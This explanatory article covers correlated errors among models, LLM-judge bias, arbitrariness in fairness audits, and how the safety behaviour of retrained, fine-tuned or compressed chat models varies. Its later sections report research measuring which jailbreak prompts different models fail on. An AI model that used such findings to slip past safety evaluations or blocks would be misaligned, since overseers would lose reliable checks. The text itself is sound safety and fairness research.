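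The share can be much higher for language models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models by asking each question 50 times. On GPQA, a hard science test, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets of answers, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. A smaller model reached 80% agreement in 62% of sets and was wrong in 36% of those.

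Still, more consistent answers were right more often for every model and test, though the correlations were weak to moderate, from 0.20 to 0.59. Each set of 50 answers came from one model, so a mistaken belief acquired in training could affect all of them. Asking a different model would help only if it makes different mistakes.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. To measure whether they share mistakes, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as kappa, but chance agreement depends on the models' accuracy:

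CAPA = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

To find the observed agreement *A*, take each possible answer to a question, multiply the probabilities the two models give it, and add up the products. Then average over all questions. *E* is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their wrong answers evenly. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every question has *k* options,

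*E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models with their accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely.

In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, always with full confidence. Both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20, and on 15 of those 20 they choose the same wrong option. Observed agreement is 0.75, expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, and CAPA is 0.48. If they had chosen different wrong options on all 20, CAPA would be 0.17. An older measure, error consistency, depends only on whether each model is right or wrong, so it would be 0.52 in both cases.

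When models give only yes-or-no decisions, without probabilities, CAPA equals error consistency. For the two loan models, it is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.56, at any approval rate, whereas their kappa depends on that rate. Calculating CAPA requires knowing the correct answers.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

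Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer:

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if they guessed among wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

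Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. On Helm, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

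Assuming random guessing, however, underestimates how often two models will choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates the expected overlap on each question from how often other models choose the same wrong answer. This adjustment helps in investigating why two models resemble each other, but it matters less to an auditor who uses one model to check another, because the check misses any mistake they share, whatever its cause.

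Shared mistakes also distort evaluations in which one language model judges another. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of less accurate models. Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges assessed written answers. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, a small model from the same family scored 71% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the small model's accuracy was 41% and Llama's was 51%. Across nine judges, similarity to the judge still predicted higher scores after adjusting for accuracy.

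These models mostly date from 2024 or earlier, but research from 2026 has found the same problem in several other settings. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote gives no way to tell which one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one.

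The evidence that better models share more mistakes is less settled. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday reasoning and found the greatest overlap in failures among weaker open models. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, was the least similar to the others. But the paper divided the number of questions both models failed by the number at least one failed, and this measure tends to be higher for weaker models because they fail more often. Two models that each fail 90% of questions, independently and at random, have an expected overlap of about 82%, while two that each fail 10% have an overlap of about 5%. CAPA adjusts for accuracy.

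### How much a second opinion is worth

When models estimate a number, a standard formula shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* estimates is as useful as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different small models that made rough estimates of quantities. Thirty such estimates are therefore worth only 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.7.

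*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At a correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of that correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

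Agreement between models can still be good evidence on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and only six of 198 GPQA problems. The paper does not count two of those six as real shared errors. In one of the remaining four problems, all the models gave an energy per mole when the answer key required it per gram. These figures can't be compared directly with Ding's 48%, which is a share of the consistent answers rather than of all questions.

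An auditor can estimate how often the models are wrong when they agree by checking a random sample of those cases. If the bank checked 200 of its 920 agreed cases against the right answers, it would expect to find about 13 errors. If it found none, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the models are wrong on less than about 1.5% of the cases where they agree.

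## Fairness audits and who bears the disagreement

An overall disagreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements are concentrated in one group. Fairness audits already compare error rates between groups, and an auditor who can retrain the model can compare disagreement rates in the same way. The usual measure is self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process make the same prediction for a person.

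### How to compare groups

The procedure comes from Cooper and colleagues:

1. Split the data into training cases and test cases.
2. Draw about 100 bootstrapped samples of the training cases, and train a model on each.
3. Run every model on every test case and calculate each person's self-consistency.
4. For each group, plot the share of people at or below each level of self-consistency, and measure the gap between the curves.
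5. Repeat with other splits to see how much the results vary.
6. Report the results beside each group's error rates, averaged over the same models.

To measure the gap in step 4, Cooper and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the area between the two curves:

*W* = ∫ |*F*₁(κ) − *F*₂(κ)| dκ

Here *F*₁(κ) and *F*₂(κ) are the shares of each group with a self-consistency of κ or less. If the curves never cross, *W* is the absolute difference between the groups' average self-consistency. *W* has no sign, so an auditor should also report the two averages to show which group is less consistent.

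Suppose the bank trains ten models and tests them on two groups of 100 applicants, each with 50 good borrowers and 50 bad ones. Every model makes ten errors in each group, five wrongful refusals and five wrongful approvals.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants all ten models get right | 90 | 80 |
| Applicants all ten models get wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Applicants five models get right and five get wrong | 0 | 20 |
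| Error rate of each model | 10% | 10% |
| Average self-consistency | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The 20 disputed applicants have a self-consistency of 0.44, which lowers their group's average to 0.89, so *W* is 0.11. An audit of error rates would find no difference between the groups. From the self-consistency scores, the auditor can conclude that the outcome depends on the choice of model for one in five people in group 2 and for nobody in group 1.

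An auditor can't conclude that a bank treats group 2 worse just because its models disagree more about that group. In group 1, all ten models refuse the same five good borrowers. In group 2, half of the models refuse each of ten good borrowers. On average, then, a model wrongly refuses five good borrowers in each group. But if other banks use similar models, someone refused in group 2 might get a loan elsewhere, while the five in group 1 would be refused each time because the models agree about them.

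The gap alone is also not enough to identify its cause. Group 2 might have fewer past cases in the training data, more people near the threshold, or outcomes that are harder to predict. Whether an unequal share of arbitrary decisions is legally or morally wrong is a separate question.

### What the benchmark data showed

Cooper and colleagues applied the procedure to the datasets that fairness researchers use most. They trained 101 models on each of ten splits, changing only the training data.

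Random forests, which combine many decision trees, left about half of the people in COMPAS with a self-consistency below 0.7. They were about equally unreliable about white and non-white individuals. The self-consistency curves for the two groups almost coincided, with a distance of 0.007, and average error rates were similar, at 35.9% and 36.9%.

The result was different on the older version of Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women, and the distance between the two groups' self-consistency curves was 0.127.

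Some of that gap is unsurprising, because the random forests were wrong about 21.2% of men and only 9.0% of women, and more errors leave more room for disagreement. Across many models with an average error rate of *a*, average pairwise disagreement can reach about 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is 33% for men and 16% for women. An auditor who finds unequal disagreement should therefore check whether one group's outcomes are harder to predict.

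Cooper and colleagues found no other gap as large, and they describe systematic differences between groups as rare. But they also found gaps in mortgage data that could matter to a lender's customers. They used 2017 records from New York (244,107 cases) and Texas (576,978 cases). For decision trees, the distance was 0.043 between racial groups in New York and 0.051 between ethnic groups in Texas, or about five percentage points in average agreement. For logistic regression, a standard linear model, both distances were below 0.001, so the gap between groups can depend on the type of model.

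### Declining to predict

Cooper and colleagues also proposed a way to avoid arbitrary predictions. All 101 models vote on a person, and the system returns the majority prediction only if self-consistency reaches a chosen minimum. Otherwise it abstains. They used a minimum of 0.75, which allows at most 14 of the 101 models to disagree with the majority.

Abstention can be very frequent under this rule, so they also tested a version called super ensembling. Each of the 101 voters is then itself a majority vote of 51 models. This removes much of the variation before the final vote, and the system abstains less often:

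| Data and model | Group | Abstention, simple vote | Abstention, super ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | Non-white | 23.2% | 4.3% |
| | White | 22.1% | 3.8% |
| COMPAS, random forests | Non-white | 53.9% | 10.6% |
| | White | 53.6% | 10.8% |
| Adult, logistic regression | Women | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| | Men | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Adult, random forests | Women | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| | Men | 28.4% | 5.4% |

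The models were also often wrong about the people set aside. On Adult, single random forests had an average error rate of 17%. The simple vote had an error rate of 8% on the people it made predictions for and close to 40% on those it set aside. Super ensembling made predictions for more people but had an error rate of 14% on them.

With random forests, the simple vote left men without a prediction two and a half times as often as women. Cooper and colleagues argue that this can be reasonable, since the alternative is less accurate and more arbitrary predictions about one group. Men might benefit if a person then reviewed their cases carefully, but they would not benefit from a long delay or an automatic refusal.

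### Are the benchmarks really close to fair?

Cooper and colleagues' most controversial claim is that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once arbitrariness is accounted for, even without methods designed to make them fairer. They found that error rates differed between groups by no more than about three percentage points on nearly every task. The exceptions were Adult and the gap between men and women in a newer employment dataset. They conclude that experiments with only a few models have often reported variation between models as unfairness.

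Individual models varied widely. One of 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 20.1% of the non-white group and 10.1% of the white group. Another did so for 17.4% and 21.2%, respectively. Their overall error rates were similar, at 36.9% and 36.0%, so a researcher who had trained only one of them could have reported bias against either group, depending on the model. Some of this variation probably comes from who happened to be in the test set rather than from the training data, because the three models with the largest gaps against non-white people were all tested on the same split.

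An average over many models is also weak evidence about the one a court uses. If that model wrongly flags non-white people twice as often as white people, other models that err in the opposite direction don't help them. The average becomes relevant if the court uses the models' combined vote, as Cooper and colleagues recommend.

A more serious problem is how the study calculates error rates. It defines the false positive rate in the usual way, as the share of people who did not reoffend whom the model wrongly flags. But in the published results, each group's false positive and false negative rates add up to its total error rate, as they would if both were shares of the whole group. Rates calculated that way can look equal across groups even when the usual rates are far apart, because the groups reoffend at different rates.

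The usual rates can be recovered from the published figures. The random forests predicted reoffending for 48.0% of non-white people, and 18.0% of the group were false positives, which leaves 30.0% correctly flagged. Adding the 19.0% whom the models missed gives 49.0% who reoffended and 51.0% who did not. The false positive rate is therefore 18.0 / 51.0, or about 35%. The same calculation gives these results for both datasets:

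| Data and group | False positives, share of whole group | Usual false positive rate | False negatives, share of whole group | Usual false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white | 18.0% | 35% | 19.0% | 39% |
| COMPAS, white | 16.0% | 26% | 19.9% | 51% |
| Adult, women | 3.7% | 4% | 5.3% | 46% |
| Adult, men | 9.7% | 14% | 11.6% | 37% |

On COMPAS, the gaps grow from two points and one point to about nine and twelve. The average model wrongly flags non-white people more often and misses more white people who reoffend. On Adult, the gap in false negatives reverses. Men have more false negatives as a share of their group because more men earn over $50,000, but the average model is more likely to miss a high-earning woman than a high-earning man.

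Abstention did not remove the COMPAS gaps either. With random forests and the simple vote, the same calculation gives false positive rates of about 20% for non-white people and 10% for white people, and false negative rates of 27% and 54%. Both groups had fewer errors overall, but the false negative gap more than doubled. The gap in how often the system predicted reoffending also grew, from 13.0 to 24.3 points. These figures cover only the 46% of people for whom the system made a prediction.

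Cooper and colleagues are right that single models vary too much to support firm conclusions about fairness, and they say explicitly that reliable violations of fairness measures should concern people. But their results don't show that COMPAS is close to fair by the usual definition of equal error rates. An auditor should always check which denominator the error rates use before comparing groups.

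### Fairness scores that change from run to run

Fairness scores can change even when the training data stay the same. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict income and employment from census records and to recognise smiles in photographs. They measured fairness between men and women by average odds, which is the average of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. This score varied widely between training runs, while a measure of overall performance barely changed.

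To find the cause, they trained 50 networks with different starting weights but the same data order, and 50 with the same starting weights but different data orders. They recorded each network's fairness score after each pass through the data. In the income task, the scores of runs that shared a data order rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. The average correlation was 0.04 for runs that shared only their starting weights.

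The last examples a network sees in training have a particularly strong effect on its fairness score. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved networks with different training histories and trained them further on the same sequence of examples. The networks' fairness scores converged within roughly one pass through the data.

This seems to contradict Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who found that fixing only the order of the training examples hardly reduced disagreement. But they counted changed predictions on individual images, whereas a fairness score is a total for a group. The last few training examples probably push predictions for many members of a group in the same direction, which moves the score. New starting weights may change as many people's predictions, but in both directions, so the effects largely cancel out. An auditor therefore can't infer from a stable fairness score that individual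 decisions are stable.

Predictions were least stable for high-earning women, the smallest group in the income data. The share whose prediction changed at least once during late training was almost twice as high as in any other group. This does not necessarily contradict the Adult results, where men's predictions were less consistent. Most women in Adult earn less than $50,000, which models predict easily, so women's average self-consistency can be high even if predictions for the high earners are unstable. The two studies also used different census data. A comparison by sex alone could miss this problem, so an auditor should also compare people with the same true outcome. For the bank, that means comparing good borrowers in one group with good borrowers in another.

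Ganesh and colleagues suggest a way to estimate how much a fairness score varies between training runs with less computation. An auditor can train one network, save a copy after each of 50 late passes through the data, and measure the fairness of every copy, rather than train 50 networks. The spread across passes in one run closely matched the spread across separate runs. The two did not differ significantly in a statistical test, though this is weaker evidence than a test of equivalence would give. The method suits networks whose accuracy has levelled off, and it doesn't capture the effect of collecting different data.

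Because the last training examples have a strong influence, developers can also manipulate an audit by reordering the data. In one experiment, Ganesh and colleagues rearranged the data for a single extra training pass so that it ended with equal numbers of high- and low-earning women. This produced fairness scores competitive with those of established methods for reducing bias. Ending with three women of one income class for every one of the other made the scores much worse, while overall accuracy held up. Both orderings used the same dataset, so inspecting its contents would not have revealed the manipulation.

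A developer could save many versions of a network and submit the one that happens to score best. The auditor should ask how the developer chose the submitted version and test it on cases the developer didn't use to choose it. Reporting the fairness score as a range over several runs also helps. Differences in arithmetic rarely change a fairness verdict, but a new training run changes far more decisions.

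### When fairness methods increase disagreement

Making a model fairer after an audit can make individual decisions more arbitrary. Long and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, applied the same fairness method to each, and compared each person's scores before and after.

One experiment used data on US high-school students. The ten original random forests had similar accuracy and mostly agreed. Applying the fairness method narrowed the gaps between groups and reduced accuracy only slightly. Afterward, predictions were consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin toss.

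A second experiment used 50,000 records from ENEM, the Brazilian university entrance exam, to predict whether a student would do well in the humanities. The fairness methods cut the average gap in error rates between racial groups from 28 percentage points to four, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But under two of the methods, scores became more stable for the half of students with more consistent scores and much less stable for the other half.

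A fairness requirement can increase disagreement between models even though it rules some of them out. Long and colleagues explain this with a model whose only setting is its decision threshold. One threshold makes the fewest errors, so without a fairness requirement every developer would choose it. The gap between groups at that threshold is 0.15. Limiting the gap to 0.10 rules out that threshold and the ones close to it, but leaves acceptable thresholds on both sides. The best remaining threshold on one side has the same accuracy and fairness score as the best on the other. A developer must pick one of the two, and the choice determines the decision for everyone whose score lies between them.

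They also prove that equal accuracy between groups puts no useful limit on disagreement. If each model is wrong on a share ε of every group, *m* models can have an ambiguity of up to

min(100%, *m*ε)

To reach this limit, each model must err on different people. With an error rate of 10%, ten models are enough to give every person conflicting predictions, even though each model is equally accurate for all groups. The proof allows any model, however contrived, so it shows what a fairness score can't rule out but doesn't predict what an audit will find.

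The increase isn't inevitable. With a third method, called Leveraging, the ten models agreed on 90% of the ENEM students. Long and colleagues don't find that result concerning, though the outcome still depended on the seed for one student in ten. When they applied one method's fairness requirement loosely and then strictly, the spread of scores barely changed, and in both cases it was very different from that of the original models. How a method achieves fairness may therefore matter more than the level of fairness it achieves.

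Averaging several of the adjusted models brought the spread back down. For the students whose scores varied most, it took an average of 30 models on ENEM and 17 on the high-school data to reduce the variation to its level before the fairness method. The averages stayed fair in these tests, although Long and colleagues have no proof that they always will. An auditor who recommends a fairness method should measure self-consistency before and after the developer applies it, since the fairness score does not measure this change.

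### A prison system where models mostly agree

The Catalan prison study by Singh and Castillo is a useful test of how much this matters because it concerns a system in use. Since 2009, prison staff in Catalonia have used RisCanvi, which predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend based on 43 facts about them. Staff and judges consider its risk levels in decisions about parole and prison conditions.

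Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 prison releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted a person as reoffending if they committed a new crime within five years of release and returned to prison to serve a sentence for it. This is a better outcome measure than rearrest, which also depends on whom the police choose to arrest. Overall, 39% reoffended. Researchers at the Catalan justice department helped turn the legal rules into a labelling program, and its labels matched the official ones for releases from 2010 to 2015.

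They trained on earlier releases and tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019. They built simple points-based models from ten seeds, then searched near each one for models with smaller gaps in error rates by age, sex and nationality. Progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the search produced the 78 models whose average agreement was 91%.

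To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo compared it with the lowest agreement that the models' error rates allow, which occurs when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. If *K* models have an average error rate of *L*, μ = *KL* is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the fractional part of μ, then

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(*K* − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [*K*(*K* − 1)/2]

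This is the paper's Proposition 1, which applies to any finite set of yes-or-no models, and to each group separately if *L* is the error rate in that group. The basic models that the search started from were wrong about 35% of people in the test set. For 78 models with that error rate, μ is 27.3 and the formula guarantees only 54% agreement.

The observed agreement was therefore far above the minimum in every group and at every tolerance tested. Singh and Castillo argue that the existence of many similarly accurate models does not by itself mean severe arbitrariness, and that a worst-case analysis can greatly exaggerate the problem.

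However, exceeding the guarantee means little at such a high error rate. Average agreement among many models can hardly fall below 50% whatever they predict, so a guarantee of 54% rules out almost nothing. The comparison is more informative for accurate models, since the guarantee rises to about 82% at an error rate of 10%.

Singh and Castillo contrast their result with the high disagreement that others have reported on COMPAS. Much of the difference may come from the type of model, since simple additive models seem to agree fairly well on both the Catalan and COMPAS records. Cooper and colleagues also trained logistic regression models on COMPAS, and their average self-consistency was 0.883, with 0.880 for non-white people and 0.888 for white people. That is close to the Catalan figure, even though the models were wrong about a third of people. With random forests, half of the people had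 a self-consistency below 0.7.

The Catalan figure also depends on how Singh and Castillo found their models. They kept at most ten models per seed, and models from the same seed may resemble each other. Marx and colleagues, working with the COMPAS records, looked for models that would reverse a particular person's prediction, but Singh and Castillo did not. They acknowledge this and describe their self-consistency as a property of their training procedure. Even so, about 30% of prisoners got a different prediction from at least one of the 78 models. Both this figure and the 91% are accurate, so a prison service could cite the 91% and a prisoner's lawyer the 30%.

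Models can agree about a prisoner and still be wrong. The basic models wrongly predicted reoffending for 43% of the people in the test set who did not reoffend. One likely reason is that the training data included people released from 2015 to 2018 only if they had reoffended. It takes five years to confirm that someone has not reoffended, and that period was not yet over for the others.

Comparisons involving small groups are uncertain, and Singh and Castillo advise caution about them. Only 655 of the 17,542 releases were of women. If the test set had the same share of women, it contained about 70, and a changed prediction for one woman would shift the group's disagreement rate by 1.4 percentage points. Failing to find unequal disagreement for women would therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

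## Safety evaluation and whether retrained models behave alike

Safety evaluators usually test a single language model to see whether it will help with harmful requests. Users often get a different version, because developers retrain models, adapt them to new tasks and compress them to save money. Suppose a company's chat model refuses 95% of harmful test prompts, and the company blocks the 5% it answers. If a retrained version also refuses 95% but answers a different 5%, the blocks won't catch the new failures. Evaluators therefore need to know whether a safety result for one model holds for another trained the same way.

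Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, it learns from example conversations and preferences between answers. It usually learns to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Customers may then fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on their own data. Each stage has its own random seed, so a developer can rerun one stage and keep the others fixed.

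### Comparing models that write text

Two written answers rarely match word for word, so evaluators have a judge label each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and count the prompts on which the labels differ. The direction of a flip matters too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a study of one form of compression, uses this measure:

conditional flip rate = (prompts the original refuses and the new version answers) / (prompts the original refuses)

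*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) shows why measuring disagreement helps. A small Llama model complied with 180 of 400 harmful test prompts. A compressed copy, which stored each weight in four bits, stopped complying with 54 of those and started complying with 13 others. Compliance fell by 10.3 percentage points, while the compliance label changed on 16.8% of the prompts. Although the copy was safer overall, it complied with 13 of the 220 prompts that the original had not complied with, a conditional flip rate of 5.9%.

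Such counts are unreliable when they use a single answer per prompt because, as Larsen found, the same model can refuse a request and then comply with it. Evaluators can instead collect many answers to each prompt and calculate a failure rate, the share of answers that are not refusals. Each model then has a list of failure rates, and the correlation between two models' lists measures whether they fail on the same prompts. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated. But correlation ignores the overall level of failure. If one model fails exactly half as often as another on every prompt, their correlation is still 1, so evaluators should also report the average failure rates.

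### What happens when developers rerun pretraining

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, applied this method to 150 small models. They started with 75 public one-billion-parameter base models, which had only been pretrained. These covered 25 data recipes, or ways of selecting and filtering the pretraining text, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. They then post-trained each base model twice on the same data, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the 150 resulting models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. Jailbreak prompts aim to make a model comply with requests it should refuse.

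With only 20 answers per prompt, sampling noise would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly. Chang and colleagues removed this effect with a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = *r* / √(*ρ*₁*ρ*₂)

Here *r* is the observed correlation, and *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the reliabilities of the two lists. Each model's reliability was estimated by dividing its 20 answers to each prompt into two sets of ten and correlating the failure rates from the two sets. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of all 20 answers is 2*h*/(1 + *h*). For example, if *h* is 0.90 for both models, each reliability is 0.947, and an observed correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.84 after correction.

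| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation | Second model's failure rate on the first model's weakest tenth of prompts, relative to the first model's | Share of the first model's near-certain failures that are also near-certain for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

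(A near-certain failure is a prompt on which the model fails at least nine times in ten.)

Rerunning pretraining on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Which prompts a model fails on therefore depends much more on the particular pretraining run than on the data.

Differences between training runs matter more to an evaluator ranking types of attack than to one looking for prompts that work. The prompts that worked best against one model succeeded only about 7% less often against a model from another run. But the most successful of the 91 attack types was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, and in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs.

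The last column of the table partly reflects sampling noise. If a model has a 90% chance of failing on a prompt each time it answers, it has only about a 68% chance of failing at least 18 times in 20 answers. Some near-certain failures would therefore seem to disappear even if the evaluator tested the same model twice.

The data recipe mattered more for how often a model failed. It accounted for an estimated 49% of the variance in average failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. These shares are imprecise, and the interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. Even so, a developer who trained one model on each of two recipes to compare them would often pick the wrong recipe. In 23.4% of such comparisons, the recipe with the lower average failure rate across all six of its models produced the single model that failed more often. One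 model's average failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the spread between recipes. Using three pretraining runs reduced the error to 1.99 points.

### Why saving the seed is not enough

A developer may not be able to recreate a tested model by reusing its seed. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more, with the same starting weights and data order. After post-training, the average correlation between models from different runs among these three was 0.844. For the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models from different seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run, so reusing the seed preserved very little of the original pattern of failures.

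The likely cause is the inexact arithmetic of graphics processors, which also kept Bhojanapalli and colleagues' image classifiers from giving identical predictions. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues found that training runs with the same seed had different weights after the first step. A developer who wants later models to fail on the same prompts has to keep the base model itself.

### How far the result reaches

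Judge errors could have exaggerated the difference between pairs of models that share a pretraining run and pairs that don't. Models that share a run write similar answers, so a judge may make the same mistake about both. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. The correlation without noise correction was 0.156 higher for pairs that shared a run when calculated from their labels (interval 0.036 to 0.294), and 0.203 higher when calculated from the judge's labels for the same answers. The difference is therefore real in these four models, though its size is uncertain.

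The judge was much less reliable about the failure rate. It gave an average of 52.8%, which an audit of its labels reduced to 27.8%. Kaya found an error in the opposite direction in one test, where a different judge labelled 21.1% of a model's answers harmful and people labelled 38.3% harmful. Many of the disputed answers had reached the length limit just as the model began to comply. Judges can also make the same mistakes as the models they assess, so an evaluator should have people label a sample before relying on any absolute rate.

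All the models were far smaller than leading commercial ones. On one data recipe, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. That range of sizes is too narrow to predict what happens in models hundreds of times larger. Testing large models this way takes a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each of ten pretraining runs at seven billion parameters took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

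The post-training reruns behind the 0.984 figure used the same examples in a different order, so the figure also doesn't imply that the failures would remain if the post-training data or method changed. Pretraining isn't always the more important stage, either. Chang and colleagues note that in earlier research on BERT, a 2018 language model, a new fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement on ordinary tasks than a new pretraining seed.

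Models can also match on a safety test and then diverge when they receive identical further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of one partly pretrained model different final portions of pretraining text. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After the same instruction training, the two differed by about one point on refusal, capability and instruction following. The same preference training then reduced refusals by 32.2 points in the first and 24.0 points in the second. A safety result from before a training step therefore can't replace one from after it, though the study doesn't test reruns, since the copies were trained on different data.

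### Why a range of scores is not yet disagreement

Most research on retraining and safety reports overall scores. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models from 2024 on two ordinary instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset with five seeds. They then tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests and scored each model's harmfulness as the share of requests it fulfilled.

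Fine-tuning made every combination substantially more harmful, but how much depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters scored between 0.73 and 0.82 across seeds after four passes through the data. Some of this variation came from the test itself, because the models' words were sampled partly at random, and repeated tests of one fine-tuned model also gave varying scores.

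The range shows that the models fulfilled different numbers of requests, but not how many requests they treated differently. The models at the two ends of the range left 27% and 18% of requests unfulfilled. As with error rates, they could disagree on anywhere from 9% of requests (the difference, about 40 requests) to 45% (the sum, 198 requests). Even two seeds that both scored 0.82 could disagree on up to 36% of requests. Narrowing these ranges requires the labels for individual requests.

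A larger and newer model also varied between seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the refusal rate for harmless requests differed by up to 8.0 points on one test. With only two seeds per method, the full spread could be larger.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) offers more support for testing only one model. It found that overall refusal and compliance rates varied less within model families than between them, and concluded that a single version seems reasonably representative of its family. This is convincing when a rate is close to zero. On one test, several generations of Llama models each complied with fewer than 0.12% of harmful prompts, so any two of them differed in whether they complied on fewer than 0.24%. The conclusion is less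 convincing for wrongful refusals, which rose from 6.62% in an older Llama model to 8.61% in a newer one. With those rates, the two models could disagree on anywhere from about 2% to 15% of prompts.

### Compressed reward models

Safety training depends on reward models, which score answers. Developers use the scores to train a chat model or to choose the best of several answers. Scoring many answers takes a lot of compute, so developers often compress reward models to four bits per weight and check that accuracy hardly changes.

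Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, examined individual decisions on 2,985 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Compressing one reward model with a billion parameters lowered its accuracy only from 88.41% to 88.38%, but the compressed model chose a different answer from the original in 119 pairs, or 4.0%. Sixty of these decisions went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. Across six models from the same series and four compression methods, between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions changed.

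Flips cluster where the original model gave the two answers similar scores. Let *m* be the difference between the scores, called the margin. Compression shifts the margin by an amount that varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of *σ*. The preference flips if the shift is larger than the margin and in the opposite direction. If the shifts follow a normal distribution centred on zero,

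probability of a flip = Φ(−|*m*| / *σ*)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The probability is 31% when the margin is half of *σ*, 16% when it equals *σ* and 2.3% when it is twice *σ*. In all 30 combinations of reward model and compression method that Shewale and colleagues tested, at least 89% of flips had a margin below 2*σ*.

Larger models made fewer close decisions. In one series, the share of comparisons with margins below 2*σ* fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion. The share of changed decisions on the original 2,985 pairs fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

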